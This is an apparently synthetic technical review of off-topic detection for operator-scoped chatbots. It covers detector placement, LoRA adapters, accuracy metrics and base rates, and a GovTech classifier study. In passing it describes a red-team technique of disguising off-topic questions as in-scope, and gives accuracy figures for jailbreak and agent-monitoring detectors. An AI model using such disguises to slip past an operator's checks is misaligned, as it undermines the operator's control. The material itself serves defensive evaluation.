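# Detecting unwanted topics in chatbot conversations: separate classifiers and guardrail adapters

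## What is an unwanted topic, and where can a detector sit?

Topic detection in a chatbot means deciding whether a message belongs to a subject that the chatbot's operator wants to keep out of the conversation. The operator is the company or public body that deploys the chatbot, usually for one narrow job. In *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, Mallagundla and Patel (2026) give the example of a telecom company's billing assistant, which should talk about invoices, payments and refunds and avoid tax or legal advice. Answers outside the job cost money to generate, and some carry legal risk. In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) mention chatbots inadvertently giving medical or legal advice.

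A guardrail is a mechanism that an operator adds to a chatbot to keep out unwanted or harmful content. The detector is the part that decides whether to flag a message. If it does, the user usually gets a refusal or a stock reply.

An insurer might let its chatbot discuss the company's policies and its customers' claims, but not want it to give medical advice, discuss politics or write code.

### Banned lists and assigned scopes

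The insurer can turn this wish into a rule by listing the banned subjects (medical advice, politics, programming) or by describing the chatbot's job and treating everything else as unwanted. An unwanted topic is a subject that either rule excludes. A user message outside the job is off-topic, which Chua and colleagues define as "irrelevant to the domain or scope specified in the system prompt". The system prompt is the operator's written instructions to the chatbot.

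Commercial products exist for both approaches. According to AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content*, a customer of Amazon's cloud service can enter up to 30 "denied topics", each with a definition of at most 200 characters and up to five sample phrases. OpenAI's *Off Topic Prompts* describes a check that starts from the scope. The operator writes a short description of the business, and a language model compares each message with it and returns a confidence score between 0 and 1. The check triggers when the score is above a threshold the operator sets, which is 0.7 in OpenAI's example.

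The two rules give different results when a customer asks an insurer's chatbot for a lentil soup recipe. The list allows the message, because hardly any insurer would think to include soup as a banned topic, while the scope excludes it. Banning "everything except insurance" doesn't solve this, at least at AWS, which tells customers not to define topics by negation or exception.

A scope can be unclear at the edge of the chatbot's job. An insurer's customer might ask whether a policy pays for physiotherapy, then ask whether physiotherapy would help. The second question is a request for medical advice, but it arises naturally in a conversation about a claim, so an explicit ban makes the insurer's wish clearer. NVIDIA's *Llama-3.1-NemoGuard-8B-Topic-Control* describes a topic detector that combines the two rules. Anything outside the chatbot's assigned role counts as off-topic by default, and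 the operator can also block subjects within the role.

### Unwanted and harmful are different properties

| Message to the insurer's chatbot | On the banned list | Outside the scope | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does my policy cover physiotherapy after a knee operation? | No | No | No |
| Which exercises should I do after a knee operation? | Yes | Yes | No |
| How do I make lentil soup? | No | Yes | No |
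| How do I claim for a stolen bicycle that I still have? | No | No | Yes |

The bicycle question is a request for help with fraud, but it is clearly about claims, so a perfect topic detector would pass it and a perfect harm detector would stop it. A perfect topic detector would stop the exercises and the soup, which a perfect harm detector would pass.

Harm detectors come with their own categories. The best-known example is Llama Guard, which Meta made by fine-tuning its Llama 2 language model and described in *Llama Guard* (2023). *DynaGuard* (2025) reproduces a Llama Guard prompt whose categories include violent crimes, hate and self-harm, as well as "specialized advice" and "elections", which overlap with the insurer's bans on medical advice and politics. No category covers soup or an ordinary Python script, so the insurer can learn little from a high score on a test of harmful messages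 about how well a detector would catch either.

*CantTalkAboutThis* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes safety training from topic rules by who sets the rules. Safety training teaches a model to avoid toxic or biased replies through predefined behaviours, whereas each operator writes its own topic rules. In the paper's example, a flight-booking assistant has just confirmed a reservation when the user asks how to get a pilot's licence. The question is harmless and related to flying, but it is outside the assistant's task.

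Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) take the harmless cases more seriously in *OffTopicEval*. They argue that when a chatbot answers a forbidden but harmless question, its operator has lost control of it, and that other safeguards may fail too. Their benchmark counts off-topic answers, so it does not measure the link to harm. It is easier to accept the more modest claim that an insurer that cannot get its chatbot to refuse requests for soup recipes has little reason to trust it to tell questions about claims from questions about medicine.

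Whether a message is unwanted also depends on the application. A physiotherapy clinic's chatbot should answer the question about exercises. NVIDIA suggests that a bank might block the topic of insurance claims, but claims are an insurer's main business. Chua and colleagues therefore write their detector as a function F(S, U) of the system prompt S and the user's message U, which equals 1 when U is off-topic for S and 0 otherwise. A detector that receives only U can work for one application if it was trained on that application's rules, but it cannot apply different rules for the bank and the insurer. Chua and colleagues note that if S is as loose as "chat about anything", the idea of an off-topic message loses most of its meaning.

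### Language models, hidden states and heads

A language model is a program that predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. It assigns a probability to each possible next token given all the tokens before it, so that the probability of a whole text is the product

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁).

The chat model is the language model that writes the replies users see. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training, often several billion of them, arranged in large matrices in a stack of layers. The model's input is the system prompt followed by the conversation so far. Lei and colleagues wrote system prompts for 21 specialised chatbots. Their prompts, which are fairly typical, contain a role, lists of allowed and forbidden behaviours, a fallback reply for questions out of scope, and some worked examples.

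At every token, each layer of a chat model computes a hidden state, a list of often several thousand numbers that later layers use to predict the next token. As Mallagundla and Patel explain, the hidden state at each token depends only on the text up to that token, and the model computes it the same way whether it is reading the user's message or writing its own reply. The model therefore produces a numerical summary of the conversation so far as a by-product of answering.

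The model's last component, the language-model head, converts the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A classification head does the same job for a handful of labels. In its simplest form it multiplies the hidden state h by a list of weights w, adds a constant b and squeezes the result into a probability:

p(off-topic) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))).

A detector can also write its verdict as text instead of using a classification head. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* that the two formats have different training requirements. With a new head, the hidden states of acceptable and unacceptable messages only need to be separable. A written verdict uses the existing head, so training has to move probability across a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens onto the few words that express the verdict.

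Either way, operators usually fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on examples of one task, here labeled messages. Full fine-tuning updates all of the model's weights, so the operator has to store a second model as large as the first.

### LoRA

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper way to fine-tune. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each weight matrix W that they want to adapt and train a small addition to it:

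W′ = W + (α/r) · BA.

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, and the constant α scales the addition. B starts as all zeros, so training begins from exactly the original model.

Full fine-tuning adjusts all d × k numbers in a weight matrix, while LoRA adjusts only r × (d + k), the combined size of its two smaller matrices. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives a dimension of 4,096 and a rank of 8 as typical. A square matrix of that size holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights, and the two LoRA matrices hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or one for every 256 in the original.

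NVIDIA's topic detector is a real example with the same rank. It adapts seven kinds of matrix in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, using r = 8 and α = 32, so the product BA is multiplied by four. NVIDIA's download page for *llama-3.1-nemoguard-8b-topic-control* lists the trained addition as an 83.9-megabyte file. At four bytes per parameter, that is about 21 million parameters, roughly a quarter of one percent of the base model's total.

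After training, the operator can permanently add the product of B and A to W, and the resulting model runs exactly as fast as the original. Keeping B and A separate from W instead lets the operator switch the addition on and off or swap it for another.

### Five positions for a detector

The insurer can check a user's message before the chat model answers, the reply as it appears, or the finished reply. AWS checks both users' messages and the model's replies, while NVIDIA's detector checks only the user's latest message. The bigger choice is where to run the detector's computation.

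**A small separate classifier.** A separate classifier is a model outside the chat model that reads the text and labels it allowed or not allowed. Chua and colleagues built one from a 33-million-parameter embedding model, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The classifier takes the system prompt and the user's message and returns the probability that the message is off-topic. The insurer would run it in front of the chat model.

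A **guard model** is a separate classifier that is itself a language model, usually with a billion parameters or more. Its size lets it apply rules written in ordinary language. For example, the insurer writes "do not give medical advice" in the instructions, and NVIDIA's model labels the last message in the conversation "on-topic" or "off-topic". OpenAI's check works similarly, with a general-purpose model as the judge. The operator has to run this second large model for each message to be checked.

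A **guardrail adapter** builds the detector into the chat model, which already has most of the language ability that a guard model needs. *LoRA-Guard* (Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues, 2024) attaches a LoRA addition and a classification head to the chat model. The system switches the addition on and uses the classification head to check a message, and switches it off and uses the ordinary head to write a reply. Because the original weights don't change, the adapter doesn't affect the replies. Elesedy and colleagues designed the system with phones in mind, since phones have little memory for a second model, and trained the adapter to detect harmful content, not unwanted topics.

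The adapter saves memory more than it saves computation. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) explains that a LoRA adapter changes all the intermediate results inside the model. So the system cannot reuse what the chat model computed for its reply and has to run the whole model again for the check.

A **hidden-state detector** takes the chat model's hidden states as its input. The chat model computes these anyway, so the detector adds little computation. The simplest form is a linear probe, which applies the classification head's formula above to the hidden states of an unaltered chat model. Krishna and colleagues also tried small networks that run alongside the chat model and use hidden states from every layer. All their versions added less than 1% to the chat model's computation, while a guard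 model of the same size adds 100%.

Mallagundla and Patel use the hidden states to label each token of a reply with one of seven business topics. The insurer could use such a detector to cut off an answer when an explanation of a claim turns into medical advice. Some designs need no training. One is kNNGuard, which *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) examines. It stores the hidden states of 50 allowed and 50 rejected example messages and classifies a new message by the stored examples closest to it, with a small text-embedding model as a second check.

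**The chat model itself.** Finally, the insurer can write its rules into the system prompt and rely on the chat model to apply them. This adds no component, but it gives the insurer no separate score that it could use to make the check stricter or looser. The user's message can also influence the model that judges it. Lei and colleagues exploited this by rewriting off-topic questions to look like part of the chatbot's job. An operator can fine-tune the chat model to keep to its rules better, as Sreedhar and colleagues did, but that changes the model that writes all the replies.

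### LoRA does not determine the position

LoRA is a training method, so a detector trained with it can sit in several positions, not only inside the chat model. Sreedhar and colleagues used LoRA to train chat models to stay on topic. NVIDIA used it with a version of the same dataset to train a guard model, and its sample configuration runs that guard model beside OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which serves as the chat model. The NVIDIA detector is therefore a separate classifier, even though the company publishes it as a file of adapter weights. If the insurer's chat model were also Llama 3.1 8B, the model the guard is built on, the insurer could load that file into it and switch it on only for checks. The same 21 million weights would then be a guardrail adapter.

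Researchers differ on whether a guardrail made by fine-tuning a chat model with LoRA is separate from the chat model. Krishna and colleagues build one for their comparison and call it separate because it needs its own full run. Elesedy and colleagues treat much the same construction as part of the chat model because the guardrail and the chat model share weights.

### Access to the chat model

Many operators rent their chat model from a company that sends back text and nothing else, which rules out some of the designs.

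| Position | Extra computation per check | Access to the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Small separate classifier | One run of a small model | Text only |
| Guard model | One run of a second language model | Text only |
| Guardrail adapter | A second run of the chat model | Weights |
| Hidden-state detector | Under 1% in the designs of Krishna and colleagues | Hidden states, in practice the weights |
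| Chat model following its system prompt | None beyond reading the instructions | Text only |

Elesedy and colleagues say that their adapter cannot work with a black-box system. Hidden-state detectors can partly avoid this restriction. The insurer could feed each message to a second, openly available model and examine that model's hidden states, as kNNGuard's method allows. The detector would then work with any chat model, but it would be a separate classifier and would need the extra run that the design was meant to avoid.

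Access also matters when the insurer changes suppliers. The insurer can keep a separate classifier unchanged, but it would have to retrain a guardrail adapter or a linear probe for the new chat model, because each of those fits the weights of one particular model.

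## How is detection accuracy measured?

Wherever the insurer places its detector, it can make two kinds of error: passing a message that is off-topic, or flagging one that is acceptable. Suppose customers send 10,000 messages in a week, of which 200 are off-topic. A detector that catches 95% of the off-topic messages and wrongly flags 2% of the acceptable ones produces these counts:

| | Off-topic | Acceptable | Total |
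|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 190 | 196 | 386 |
| Passed | 10 | 9,604 | 9,614 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The detector produced 190 true positives (TP), 196 false positives (FP), 10 false negatives (FN) and 9,604 true negatives (TN). The usual accuracy measures are ratios calculated from these four counts. The last column below shows what the same detector's results would be if half of the 10,000 messages were off-topic.

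| Measure | Formula | 2% off-topic | 50% off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 95% | 95% |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 2% | 2% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 49% | 98% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all messages | 97.9% | 96.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2 | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| F1 | 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) | 0.65 | 0.96 |
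| Macro F1 | mean of the F1 for off-topic and the F1 for acceptable messages | 0.82 | 0.96 |

Recall is the share of off-topic messages that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of acceptable messages that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are off-topic.

Plain accuracy is misleading when off-topic messages are rare. A detector that never flagged anything would be right about 98.0% of the insurer's messages, slightly more than the detector in the table. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on off-topic messages and the accuracy on all other messages, so a detector that flagged nothing would score only 50%. Alderete and colleagues use balanced accuracy for this reason. In ToxicChat, one of their test sets, 7.3% of the real user messages are toxic, so a detector that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 92.7%.

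F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which lies closer to the lower of the two. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the two classes, acceptable and off-topic messages. It can look respectable even for a poor detector, because acceptable messages are easy to get right when they are common. The macro F1 of a detector that flags nothing is therefore a useful baseline. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) tested detectors on 154 acceptable and 46 off-topic messages. One untrained model reached 77% accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.44, the same as a detector that flags nothing.

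### Base rates

The base rate, π, is the share of all messages that are truly off-topic. Precision depends on it:

precision = π · recall / (π · recall + (1 − π) · false-positive rate).

At a base rate of 2%, the detector catches 190 off-topic messages and wrongly flags 196 acceptable ones, so about half its flags are mistakes. At a base rate of 50%, it catches 4,750 and wrongly flags 100, for a precision of 98%. The detector's error rates are the same in both cases, but precision is lower in the first because there are more acceptable messages to flag wrongly and far fewer off-topic ones to catch.

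Balanced tests therefore overstate precision in live traffic. They are common because a language model can generate as many off-topic messages as a researcher wants. Chua and colleagues, for instance, generated equal numbers of off-topic and on-topic messages. An operator can correct for this by recalculating precision with the test's recall and false-positive rate and its own base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring language models, reports precision this way.

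The same formula in terms of odds makes the requirement clearer:

precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × recall / false-positive rate.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies this relation to tools that predict violent crime. At a base rate of 1%, recall must be at least 99 times the false-positive rate for half the flags to be correct. At the insurer's base rate of 2%, the ratio must be at least 49, and the example detector's ratio is 47.5. Catching every off-topic message would raise the detector's precision only to 51%, but halving its false-positive rate would raise precision to 66%. To reach 90% precision with the same recall, the detector could wrongly flag only about 21 of the 9,800 acceptable messages.

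Changing the base rate changes detectors' precision but not their ranking by precision, because a detector with a higher ratio of recall to false-positive rate has higher precision at every base rate. *HALLMARK* (2026) makes this point about tools that check citations. One of them, GPT-5.1, has a precision of only 4.0% at a base rate of 2%.

The precision the insurer needs depends on what the chatbot does with flagged messages. If it refuses to answer them, 196 customers a week don't get help with a legitimate question. The same mistakes do much less harm if the chatbot asks the customer to rephrase.

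The insurer may not know its base rate, but it can estimate it from the share of messages flagged. *Catching One in Five* (2026) gives the standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

π = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

The detector above flags 3.86% of messages, and (3.86 − 2) / (95 − 2) gives the correct 2%. When off-topic messages are rare, a small error in the assumed false-positive rate can change the estimate substantially. If the true false-positive rate were 3% and the detector still flagged 3.86% of messages, the base rate would be 0.9%. Low recall also makes the estimate uncertain, and the true rate can be much higher than the flagged rate. *Catching One in Five* considers a language model that catches about a fifth of the faults in customer conversations. If it flags 10% of cases, the true share of faults could be anywhere from 29%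 to 56%, depending on the error rates assumed.

### Thresholds and ranking

When a detector returns a score, lowering the threshold catches more off-topic messages but also flags more acceptable ones. Chua and colleagues, who work with Singapore's Government Technology Agency, report that the agency typically uses thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6.

Two common measures cover all thresholds at once. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it, usually called AUC or AUROC, has a simple meaning:

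AUC = P(a random off-topic message scores higher than a random acceptable one),

with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give 0.5. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and the area under it is

Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) · Pₖ,

where Pₖ and Rₖ are the precision and recall at the k-th threshold, going from strict to loose. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) notes, citing earlier work by Saito and Rehmsmeier, that summaries based on precision depend on the base rate while ROC summaries do not. Random scores would give an area under the precision-recall curve of about 0.02 on the insurer's traffic and 0.5 on a balanced test.

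A high AUC doesn't guarantee good results at the threshold an operator needs. Suppose 2% of acceptable messages score above every off-topic message, and the other 98% score below them all. The AUC is 0.98, but if the insurer can accept a false-positive rate of at most 1%, it must set its threshold among those top-scoring acceptable messages, so recall is zero.

In practice, a detector can have a high AUC and still miss most cases at a low false-positive rate. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* gives results for detecting actions by an AI agent that don't match the user's request. GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, has an AUC of 0.943 but a recall of 0.000 at a false-positive rate of 1%. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of detecting jailbreaks, which are messages designed to get around a model's safety training. One hidden-state detector had an AUC of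 0.942 for one kind of attack. It caught 11% of those attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%.

Chua and colleagues report a milder case with topic labels. A simple comparison of the meanings of the system prompt and the message had an AUC of 0.89. At the chosen threshold, its precision was 97% but it caught only 42% of off-topic messages, and a lower threshold would have caught more.

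An operator can set the threshold by scoring a sample of acceptable messages and choosing the value that, say, 5% of them exceed. This works only if the sample resembles live traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues set a threshold this way on 200 instructions from a curated dataset, then applied it to harmless messages from real users. The detector flagged 12% to 27% of these messages, depending on the chat model. Resetting the threshold on real messages brought this false-positive rate back to about 5%, but it also reduced the average share of attacks caught on Llama 2 from 97% to 57%.

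A detector may still rank conversations well on new data even if its threshold no longer gives the intended false positive rate. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) moved a hidden-state detector between 20 domains, and its AUC fell only from 0.952 to 0.943. When a threshold set for 5% false positives in one domain was used in another, the median false positive rate across domain pairs was 7%, but the 95th percentile was 26% to 31%. Choosing a new threshold for each domain would fix this.

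A new threshold does not help if the detector's ranking has failed. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) describes such a failure in detectors of harmful requests that combine text with images. When a detector was moved from one benchmark to another, a threshold set for 5% false positives gave as much as 79.5%, and the detector no longer ranked harmful requests above harmless ones. Measuring AUC on the new data helps show whether the ranking has failed or only the threshold needs to change.

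### Calibration

A detector is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the messages with a score of 0.8 are off-topic. The usual measure of departure from this is the expected calibration error. It sorts N predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured nine guard models of the time on datasets of harmful content and found them generally overconfident. One had an F1 of 92.8% on adversarial messages and a calibration error of 34.9%. Several gave most of their predictions a confidence above 90%. With scores bunched at the extremes, moving a threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 changes few decisions.

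Temperature scaling, one of the remedies Liu and colleagues tested, divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. This can make the scores easier to interpret, but in a two-label task it doesn't change how the messages rank, so it can't improve the trade-off between recall and false-positive rate.

Calibration also depends on the base rate. Chua and colleagues found their larger classifier well calibrated on a test set with equal numbers of on-topic and off-topic messages. If only 2% of messages are off-topic, but the messages are otherwise like those in the test set, the odds that a message with a given score is off-topic fall by a factor of 49. A score of 0.5 then means a 2% chance that the message is off-topic, 0.9 means about 16%, and 0.98 means 50%.

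### The choice of test messages

All these measures depend on which messages are in the test set and how people or models labeled them. The labels may mark topic or harm. Chua and colleagues reused several collections of harmful prompts by pairing each prompt with a random system prompt and counting it as off-topic. Some of these collections contain almost no acceptable messages, so they can be used to measure recall but not false positives, and a detector that flagged everything would have perfect recall.

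Many tests, including Chua and colleagues', use single messages. But "How long does that usually take?" could be about a claim or about recovery from surgery, and a detector needs the earlier conversation to tell which. Tests with whole dialogues measure whether it can use that context. In Sreedhar and colleagues' dialogues, for example, 11% of turns are off-topic. False positives are also more serious over a whole dialogue, because each message is another chance for one. With a false-positive rate of 2% per message and independent errors, a customer who sends ten acceptable messages has an 18% chance of at least one wrongful flag.

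Off-topic messages written by a language model are often too easy to detect. GPT-4 Turbo recognised 74% of the machine-written off-topic turns in Sreedhar and colleagues' dialogues but only 53% of the human-written ones, which were closer in meaning to the messages before them. For example, after a chatbot confirms a flight to Miami, a question about the best beaches near Miami is harder to recognise as off-topic than a request for a good book. Similarly, a test full of soup recipes would reveal little about whether the insurer's detector can separate medical advice from questions about medical cover.

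Difficult acceptable messages can make a detector look less accurate than it is. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) warns that the false-positive rate on deliberately tricky harmless cases may be higher than in ordinary traffic. A test can therefore overstate both recall and the false-positive rate, so the insurer needs to test on a sample of its own messages to find the actual rates.

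Measured accuracy also depends on where the test data comes from. An in-domain test uses data like the training data, and an out-of-domain test uses data collected independently. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained linear probes to detect attacks and harmful requests in 18 datasets. The AUC was 0.996 when the training and test messages came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when Fomin tested the probes on each dataset after training them on the others. Six of the datasets contained only malicious messages and five only harmless ones, so a probe could get many answers right by recognising the dataset. A classifier trained to identify the source dataset was right 96.6% of the time. Similarly, if a language model had written the off-topic messages and customers the acceptable ones, a topic detector could get answers right by recognising the language model's writing.

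The same message can also appear in both training and test data. Alderete and colleagues found that 219 of the 1,964 test messages in a published safety dataset were also in its training portion, and 34 of those duplicates had a different label there. They removed the duplicates before testing.

Results from different publications are often not comparable, even when they use a dataset with the same name. Mozilla.ai's *Benchmarks & Model Cards* treats two scores as comparable only if the dataset version, label definitions, measure, threshold policy and test software all match. For example, an F1 score at the threshold that works best on the test set is not comparable with one at a fixed threshold of 0.5, because an operator can't choose a threshold after seeing the correct labels.

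### Sampling error and training runs

Small test sets leave a lot of uncertainty. If a detector catches 45 of 50 off-topic messages, its measured recall is p = 90%. The Wilson interval, a standard 95% confidence interval for a proportion, is

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with n = 50 and z = 1.96. This gives about 79% to 96%. With 450 caught out of 500, the interval would be 87% to 92%. What counts is the number of off-topic messages, so a large test set can still give an imprecise recall if few of its messages are off-topic. The formula also assumes that the messages are independent, and several off-topic turns written for the same dialogue provide less information than the same number from different conversations.

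Uncertainty about the false positive rate affects precision even more. One wrongful flag among 50 acceptable messages is a false positive rate of 2%, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.35% to 10.5%. Across that interval, precision could be anywhere from 16% to 85% at the insurer's base rate and a recall of 95%.

This kind of confidence interval accounts for the choice of test messages, but not for variation between training runs. A number called the seed controls the random choices made in training, such as the starting values of new weights and the order of the examples. Across up to 15 seeds, the in-domain balanced accuracy of Alderete and colleagues' classifiers had a standard deviation of 0.4 to 2.0 percentage points, and how often they flagged harmless but suspicious-looking messages varied by as much as 13 to 18 points. A small difference between two detectors, each trained once,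 may therefore be due to chance.

The measured accuracy of detectors that compare a message with stored examples also depends on which examples are stored. Tehabsim and colleagues kept the test messages fixed and redrew only the stored examples of one such detector. Its recall for one kind of attack ranged from 0% to 100% across draws.

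## How accurate are small separate classifiers?

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) at Facebook trained a small separate classifier to keep BlenderBot, a chatbot for casual conversation, away from politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, and sex and relationships. The classifier had 256 million parameters, about a tenth as many as the chatbot. It assigned each message to one of these five topics or to a "safe" class for everything else.

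### A classifier for a fixed list of topics

The training data came from Reddit, a site with thousands of discussion forums. Xu and colleagues collected lists of forums devoted to each topic and labeled each thread with its forum's topic. This gave them a large training set without hand labeling, but many of the labels were wrong. People on religious forums also talk about other things, for example, and people discuss religion on other forums.

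For a cleaner test, they hired pairs of crowdworkers to chat about an assigned topic. The 131 conversations gave 1,811 test examples.

| Topic | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 88% | 89% | 0.88 |
| Religion | 88% | 87% | 0.87 |
| Drugs | 89% | 80% | 0.84 |
| Medical advice | 82% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Sex and relationships | 78% | 32% | 0.45 |

Xu and colleagues suspect that recall was so low for the last topic because the training forums were sexually explicit, while many of the crowdworkers talked about dating.

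The precision figures don't show how often the classifier would wrongly flag ordinary conversation, because every test conversation was about one of the five topics. Precision fell only when the classifier confused one topic with another, since labeling a message "safe" lowered recall instead. Xu and colleagues also ran a harm detector, a classifier for offensive language, on the same messages, and it flagged only 9.6% of them.

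In ordinary chats, BlenderBot changed the subject in 8.0% of its replies with the topic classifier running, compared with 2.6% with the offensive-language classifier. Some of the topic classifier's flags were probably correct, since people bring up religion or politics unprompted. But human judges preferred the chatbot without the topic classifier by 63% to 37%. This preference disappeared when both classifiers ran together, which Xu and colleagues could not explain. They favored deploying the offensive-language classifier alone.

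A classifier like this can only recognize the topics it was trained on. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) gives an extreme example with RoBERTa, a small language model often used for classification. After training on one application's labels, RoBERTa classified 96.8% of that application's messages correctly but 0% of a second application's, because it had no way to output the new labels. A more flexible detector takes the chatbot's scope as a second input and predicts whether the message is relevant to that scope.

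### How a small model judges relevance

**Comparing embeddings.** The simplest method needs no training. An embedding model turns the system prompt into a list of numbers s and the user's message into another list u, and the detector calculates their cosine similarity:

cos(s, u) = (s · u) / (‖s‖ ‖u‖).

The similarity is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The detector flags the message if the similarity is below a threshold.

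A relevant message may not resemble the system prompt. For example, "My kitchen ceiling came down last night" has little in common with "You are a friendly assistant for customers of a home insurer", although the chatbot is meant to handle such messages. An operator can reduce this problem by storing example messages and comparing each new message with those instead of the system prompt.

**Bi-encoder.** A bi-encoder also encodes the two texts separately, but training adjusts the model to the task. The system prompt rarely changes, so the operator can encode it once and reuse the result for every message. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the disadvantage as shallow interaction between the texts, because the standard design compares them only in a final step.

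Chua and colleagues' 33-million-parameter classifier is a bi-encoder, so it encodes the two texts separately. Unlike a typical bi-encoder, it passes the encoded texts through small trained layers that let each text's representation draw on the other. It then reduces each text to a single list of numbers, joins the two lists and applies a classification head.

A **cross-encoder** reads both texts as one sequence: a start marker, the system prompt, a separator and the message. A classification head then turns the final hidden state at the start marker into a score. In every layer, the model can relate any word of the message to any word of the system prompt, such as "ceiling" to "home insurer". *MetaEncoder* (2026) describes cross-encoders as consistently more accurate than bi-encoders for this reason. But the model has to process the system prompt again with every message.

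Shared vocabulary can still mislead cross-encoders. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026) examined attention heads, the components that pass information between words, in cross-encoders built for search. Some heads responded to matches between a query and a relevant passage, even when the two shared meaning but not words. But these heads also responded to irrelevant passages that shared words with the query. If an insurer's system prompt mentions cover for knee operations, a cross-encoder might score a request for knee exercises as relevant for the same reason.

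### The Singapore study

Chua and colleagues wanted a detector that operators could use before launch, when they have no messages from real users. They first defined off-topic messages and listed difficult cases, such as very short messages, messages in several languages and attempts to get around the chatbot's scope. Then they asked GPT-4o to write system prompts for imaginary chatbots, with on-topic and off-topic messages for each. For variety, they changed the subject and style of the system prompts, the length of the messages, the random words included in the request and the settings that control how predictable GPT-4o's output is.

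This produced more than two million pairs of a system prompt and a message, but the experiments used only a small part of them. Chua and colleagues used such pairs to fine-tune two models, the bi-encoder and a cross-encoder based on RoBERTa. They tested both models and several alternatives on 17,201 other pairs written by GPT-4o. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall, assuming half the test messages were off-topic.

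| Detector | AUC | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned cross-encoder | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1% |
| Fine-tuned bi-encoder | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1% |
| GPT-4o Mini, asked to label each message | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 5% |
| GPT-4o, instructed to refuse off-topic messages | – | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 6% |
| Comparison with six stored examples | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 4% |
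| Cross-encoder before fine-tuning | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 82% |
| Cosine similarity | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 1% |

The bi-encoder and GPT-4o Mini have the same F1 but make different mistakes. The bi-encoder misses more off-topic messages, and GPT-4o Mini wrongly flags about five times as many acceptable ones. If 2% of an insurer's messages were off-topic, about two thirds of the bi-encoder's flags would be correct, compared with just over a quarter of GPT-4o Mini's.

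F1 also understates how well cosine similarity did compared with the cross-encoder before fine-tuning. Cosine similarity ranked the messages much better, but its threshold was badly chosen. The untuned cross-encoder flagged almost every message, and flagging every message in a balanced test gives an F1 of 0.67.

Fine-tuning made the biggest difference. The cross-encoder was originally trained to score how similar two sentences are, and fine-tuning it on the synthetic pairs raised its AUC from 0.73 to 0.99.

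Both fine-tuned models are fast. On an Nvidia T4, a modest graphics processor, the bi-encoder checked 2,216 pairs a minute and the cross-encoder 1,919, or about 0.03 seconds per pair. The cross-encoder could check the insurer's 10,000 weekly messages in a little over five minutes.

However, the cross-encoder accepts less text than the bi-encoder. Its download page, GovTech's *stsb-roberta-base-off-topic*, lists a limit of 514 tokens for the system prompt and message combined. That is about a page of text, and a system prompt with detailed rules and worked examples can easily be longer. The bi-encoder's base model accepts about 8,000 tokens, although Chua and colleagues cut its inputs to about 1,000 in their experiments. They recommend the bi-encoder for long system prompts.

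### What the synthetic test can show

GPT-4o generated both the training and test pairs, so the F1 of 0.99 is an in-domain result. It shows that a small model can learn to compare a message with a scope far better than cosine similarity does. It is weaker evidence of how the model would handle messages from real customers.

One reason is that the labels reflect what GPT-4o classifies as off-topic, and machine-written off-topic messages are often too easy to detect. One of the paper's examples is "Write me a Python program".

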